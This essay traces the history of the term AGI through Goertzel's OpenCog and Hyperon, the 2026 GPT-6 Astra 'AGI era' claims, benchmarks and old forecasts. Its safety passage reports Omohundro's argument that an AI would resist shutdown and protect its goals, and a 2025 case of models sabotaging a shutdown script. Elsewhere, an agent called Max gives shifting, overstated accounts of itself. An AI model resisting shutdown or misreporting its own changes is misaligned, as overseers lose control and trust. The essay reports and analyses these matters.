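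In *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that its arrival is always a few years away, that believers move the date when it passes, and that the concept is vague enough to survive any failed prediction.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements that include transhumanism, Yudkowsky's rationalists and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). They trace those movements in turn to twentieth-century eugenics. Goertzel represents cosmism, the movement whose adherents hope humanity will merge with its machines and spread through the universe. Globaia, which draws on their paper, reproduces his 2010 prediction of "spacetime engineering and scientific 'future magic'".

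Part of this genealogy is right. Goertzel never hid his cosmism, and DeepMind did look for its first funding at a Singularity Summit. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people who warn most loudly about extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, which fits what happened among Bostrom's readers. But we can't tell from an idea's disreputable origins whether a machine can do a given job. Alchemists had strange motives too, and chemists still adopted some of their apparatus. Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on origins. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but nobody can do that for a system intended for everything, and this problem gets worse as the systems improve.

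The usual answer to the critics is that capabilities have risen. Musser reports a strong form of this answer from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who, together with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Predicting the next word is formally a narrow task, but doing it well requires grammar and much knowledge of the world, and a model that has learned all this can handle an open-ended set of requests. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete". The argument doesn't apply to people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but he says language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

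Joscha Bach, another veteran of the AGI community, disagrees. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than people, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. On that standard, a model that needs most of the internet to become competent lacks the generality that the "G" was supposed to stand for. A higher benchmark score could not settle the disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas is asking what a trained system can do and Bach is asking how it came to be able to do it.

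The growing capability of AI systems is strong evidence against the claim that "AGI" is an empty term. It does little to answer the criticism that the term is branding, because a company can have a remarkable product and still choose a name for it that suits its investors.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He presented this as a personal belief and left users to judge for themselves. According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. This definition is looser than the one in OpenAI's charter and omits the charter's reference to work.

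Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing by Frederic Lardinois of *The New Stack*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, referring to the earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that "AGI" had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one.

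Altman had apparently said much the same about the word only days before. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term". This is thin evidence, since a bot wrote the post and did not name the podcast, but it is consistent with Altman's earlier remarks. He told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* covers his later interview on the Big Technology Podcast.

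Five days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang may be right, but he would have had commercial reasons to make the announcement even if he were wrong.

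The nonprofit that runs Goertzel's old conference replied on 10 September. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It then sets Astra's results beside the tests that researchers had proposed over the years, after conceding that none of these has general acceptance. The main scores it collects are these:

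| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks in ordinary computer software | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs through a command line | 57.9% |
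| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many disciplines | 57.2% |

Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to what Goertzel and Pennachin meant by general intelligence, because it measures how well a system handles something new. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard connection to the test, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is better for comparing companies, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do, since people taking the test keep their train of thought between moves too. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, nevertheless warns that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

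The society distinguishes what each system did. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting any one system with the combined achievements of several would overstate its generality. This is a fair point, and it is consistent with the community's earlier criticism, since it had always complained about collections of narrow programs.

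Astra had no direct results on many of the older tests. For the Imitation Game, Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, the society used evidence from earlier GPT models instead. Its list also includes the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into a strange kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A model that only operates software would need a robot to attempt this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage had agreed beforehand that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

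## What became of the people, the ideas and the forecasts

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, did not join in the announcements of September 2026. That month he told the *Financial Times* it was premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg is now Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist and managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays that he directs with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google research executive. In their launch essay, the three directors reserve the term "AGI" for a system with every mental ability that people have. They expect AI to gain the abilities it still lacks soon.

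### Who joined the neural-network laboratories

Legg did his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI. Hutter became a professor at the Australian National University and joined DeepMind in 2019. Jan Leike, another of Hutter's doctoral students, worked on AI safety at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Moshe Looks, who wrote MOSES, went to Google, where he helped develop a way to train neural networks on tree-structured data.

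AIXI probably made the move to deep learning easier for Hutter and his students. It defines how an ideal agent would behave but leaves open what sort of program should predict what comes next, and a neural network is a reasonable candidate.

In 2023 DeepMind researchers including Hutter developed this connection in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. A good predictor can also compress files, because a program can store a likely continuation in fewer bits than an unlikely one. Chinchilla, an LLM trained mainly on text, compressed fragments of photographs to about 43% of their original size, against 59% for the PNG image format. The comparison leaves out the size of Chinchilla itself, which would outweigh any saving, but it shows that a network trained mainly on text had learned regularities that also helped it compress images.

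Researchers with their own architectures mostly kept to them. Pei Wang continued to develop NARS at Temple University. Joscha Bach, who built MicroPsi, an architecture in which simulated needs steer an agent's thinking, now works at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* lists Goertzel as head of SingularityNET and chair of the society, which held the conference in San Francisco in 2026.

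### A measure of intelligence and a safety argument

In the early 1990s Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Legg and Hutter published a related but mathematically exact definition in 2007. They defined an agent's intelligence as the weighted sum of the rewards it can expect to earn in every environment a computer could simulate. An environment's weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it.

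Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 4 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns full reward only in the first scores 0.25, while one that earns full reward only in the other two scores about 0.06. The measure therefore rewards breadth but gives most of the credit for simple environments.

Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Program length also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that an unfavourable choice of language could push even AIXI close to the lowest possible score, which weakens the measure's claim to be universal. The idea of testing agents across many environments has lasted better than the formula. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe turned it into a practical test with automatically generated interactive tasks,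 and the AGI Society includes their test in its list of proposed tests.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at the first AGI conference in 2008, has probably been the most influential paper from the conference series. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess will win more games if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it gets more computing power. A capable enough planner would therefore have reasons to protect itself, guard its goals and acquire resources, even though its designers asked for none of this. Omohundro argued that the same holds for almost any goal unless designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom developed the argument under the name "instrumental convergence", and it became a standard part of the case that advanced AI is dangerous.

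The argument assumes a system that pursues a goal consistently and plans well ahead, and it isn't obvious how well LLMs fit that description. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down mid-task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined similar behaviour in Gemini and found that it disappeared when they told the model clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. At least in that case, ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

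Goertzel never accepted Yudkowsky's thesis that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) calls it "extremely incorrect", though he grants that companies are proceeding without adequate care. His conference was an early venue for an argument that his opponents have used ever since.

### Hand-written logic and the quarrel over hybrids

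The leading laboratories built models that learn ways of reasoning during training, and agents that can keep notes in ordinary text. They did not use hand-designed reasoning over a shared Atomspace.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, from about 2022, Goertzel takes what he considers the moderate position that neural networks could be an important component of an AGI but could not become one by themselves. He thought they learned shallow patterns in text without modelling the world the text describes. His example, which he thought came from Gary Marcus, was a network asked how to get a large table through a small door. It suggested a table saw, apparently treating this as a saw for cutting tables. Its training text had included descriptions of table saws, but it failed to use that information.

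This diagnosis fits the models of 2026 much less well. During the ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra kept compact symbolic notes on each unfamiliar environment, recording details such as the position of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms attached to it, and what each control did. Marcus (2026), who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

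Marcus has a good case that symbols are useful, but that doesn't settle whether people need to design them. If Astra developed its notation through training, its success counts against Goertzel's older practice of specifying node types, links and inference rules in advance.

Neural networks paired with proof checkers are a clearer example of a hybrid. People wrote the rules of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A neural network can propose a step, receive an error message, and try again. This resembles cognitive synergy as Goertzel defined it in 2017, because one process helps another that is stuck. But Lean's logic is exact, and it works without PLN's estimated strengths and confidences or a store of everyday knowledge. The success of such pairings is evidence for combining different methods, but not for OpenCog's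 particular combination.

### Hyperon

Goertzel's own hybrid is Hyperon. He and his colleagues describe it in their 2023 paper as a mostly new system, redesigned to run at larger scale and be easier to use. It keeps the Atomspace, adds a version that can be spread across many machines, and has its own programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are structures in the Atomspace, so the system can inspect and rewrite them with the same operations it applies to facts. They argue in the paper that neither current LLMs nor anything centred on them will reach human-level AGI.

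OmegaClaw, the first part of Hyperon that ordinary people could easily talk to, relies heavily on LLMs. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes it as a framework for agents that keep running between conversations. An ordinary LLM writes the messages, a loop written in MeTTa decides what to do next, and the Atomspace supplies memory and some symbolic reasoning, part of which uses Wang's logic from NARS. Goertzel says the more ambitious components, including one to connect an LLM's internal activity to structures in the Atomspace, are still to come. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) reports on a white paper that sets out the fuller plan, in which neural and symbolic methods share one memory. Hyperon is meant to run PRIMUS, a design for a whole mind.

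Goertzel's main example is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. He gave Max a mathematical paper on honesty that he had produced with several LLMs. Max objected that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own inconsistencies, and cited a time when Max had overrated itself without noticing. Goertzel agreed, and added a theorem showing that no penalty for dishonesty works on defects the agent can't detect. He stresses that Max is not a human-level AGI.

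The objection was good, but the conversation is weak evidence for Hyperon. An LLM without an Atomspace might have made the same point, and Goertzel ran no comparison. Max's account of the earlier incident also changed. In one message, a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and in a later message it had exposed two. According to the post's subtitle, Max "reprogrammed itself", but Max's last message on the subject described the new checks as dormant and not yet part of its continuous loop.

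Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written a week after the 2026 conference, proposes a much better way of finding out what the parts contribute. His team would measure an agent on many kinds of task, add one mechanism, measure again under matched conditions, and keep the mechanism only if it helped. To separate the value of each mechanism from the synergy between them, the team would test them alone and together. Suppose the basic agent solves 40% of the tasks, 45% with mechanism X, 50% with Y, and 70% with both. The synergy is

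$$70-45-50+40=15 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This is close to the experiment that OpenCog's sceptics could have asked for. Goertzel also now expects a good component to improve some measurable abilities as soon as the team adds it, although he still thinks a larger jump may come when many components work together. The design is therefore easier to refute than it was under the older view that a half-built system should show little. Testing every combination remains impractical, since 20 mechanisms can be combined in more than a million ways.

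The team had not run the programme. Goertzel admits in the same post that the team did not yet have the set of tests, and he calls the cycle of self-improvement a hypothesis. Hyperon therefore had no measured gain in general intelligence to compare with the scores of the large laboratories' models.

Crypto tokens paid for much of this work. Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a marketplace where AI programs could buy services from one another. That December, the first sale of its token, which traded under the symbol AGI, raised about $36 million in roughly a minute. In 2024 SingularityNET joined the crypto projects Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which set out to merge their tokens. Ocean left the following year.

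An organisation like SingularityNET keeps a reserve of tokens and spends or sells them to pay for research. If the price falls by 80%, the same reserve buys 80% less research. News of progress towards AGI can also raise the price, which gives Goertzel a financial interest in optimism, much as Nvidia's sales give Jensen Huang one. The tokens eased the shortage of money that had held back OpenCog, though SingularityNET's funds were tiny beside those of OpenAI or Google.

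### The forecasts

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", a forecast that held only if people really tried. By the Singularity he meant a period in which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can't foresee the results. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he told the 2009 Singularity Summit that it was seven years away on the same condition, which kept the date at 2016, and he closed by asking for money and C++ programmers.

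Goertzel's forecast of a Singularity by 2016 was almost impossible to refute because it depended on people trying hard enough. When 2016 passed without a Singularity, he could answer that nobody had made the effort. If he had named a budget and number of staff, others could have checked whether the world had met his terms. In late 2014, about two years before the original deadline, he announced a collection of his older essays in *Happy Newtonmas fellow humans…* under the title *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. His later date for AGI is 2029, which he discusses in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to IFLScience, one of his arguments for that date is that by 2029 or 2030 a single computer would probably have about as much computing power as a human brain.

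Legg's forecast has held up better. At the end of 2011 he repeated his earlier estimate that human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average date of 2028 because his distribution had a long tail of later years. In 2026 he could still hold that estimate while saying that AGI had not arrived.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people who attended AGI-09, the second AGI conference, in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the rest worked in companies or independent research groups. All but four were actively doing AI research. The respondents estimated when AI would pass a third-grade school test, pass the Turing test, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass human intelligence. They also answered questions about technical approaches, the effect of $100 billion a year in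 funding, and the chance of a bad outcome for humanity.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Goertzel's ten-year forecast was much bolder than the typical view at his own conference. AI Impacts warns that people who attend such conferences are probably unusually optimistic about dates.

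The survey's median forecast for the Turing test has held up so far. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, as the person 73% of the time. That result came between the survey's 10% and 50% dates. It doesn't fully settle the forecast, because the survey's organisers had encouraged respondents who asked to think of a one-hour test, which is harder to pass with tricks. One respondent foresaw that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

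The respondents were less accurate about how human-level AI would be reached. Most favoured integrating several approaches, as OpenCog did, over concentrating on one. They also thought massive funding would bring the dates forward by only a few years. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that several even expected such funding to slow progress, because researchers would turn to administration and making money. Many thought a few dedicated people needed to make theoretical breakthroughs first.

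Laboratories concentrated on neural networks, and by Musser's account the pursuit of AGI steered trillions of dollars of investment. The respondents were partly right about breakthroughs, since eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in 2017. Present-day agents also combine a network with search engines, code and proof checkers. But most of what these agents can do comes from the network, which would not have become so capable without the money that the respondents thought would matter little.

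### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

Goertzel still argues in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that scaling transformers alone will not lead to AGI. He writes that ten times the training computation now yields only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. This is expensive but isn't necessarily a plateau, since a thousandfold increase would multiply performance by eight if each tenfold increase continued to double it. Laboratories also improve their models in other ways, such as training them on problems with checkable answers and running many agents at once.

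In September 2026 Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, but faster. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

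The Navier–Stokes result does not contradict Goertzel's remark about Astra, because a stronger internal model found the proof and Astra only formalised and verified it. But the result refutes any general claim that neural networks only rearrange what people have already done, because nobody had written the proof before and so it could not have been in the training data.

It is harder to say how much of the creativity came from the machines. *Live Science* reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies, so Goertzel could argue that the creative spark lies in choosing a question and having the first idea. That standard would be demanding, since many excellent mathematicians spend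 their careers on other people's questions. Mathematics also suits these systems because a computer can check the answer, and Marcus suspects that models like Astra will do less well on open-ended tasks in the real world.

The results don't refute the objection about continual learning. Spending a week on a proof slightly changes how a person does mathematics. An LLM can use what it has found while its notes remain available, but its weights ordinarily stay the same until its makers train it again. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out new rules within a session, but not that it builds up skill over months of varied work. OmegaClaw's permanent memory addresses this weakness, though storing a record of an experience is not the same as becoming more skilled from it.

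Bach's complaint about efficiency also stands. He asked for a system that learns better than people while reading far less. The best evidence against him is that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The machines may not compare badly on total effort. According to *Live Science*, about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which is about a century of uninterrupted work by one agent, and human mathematicians had put a great many years into the problem too.
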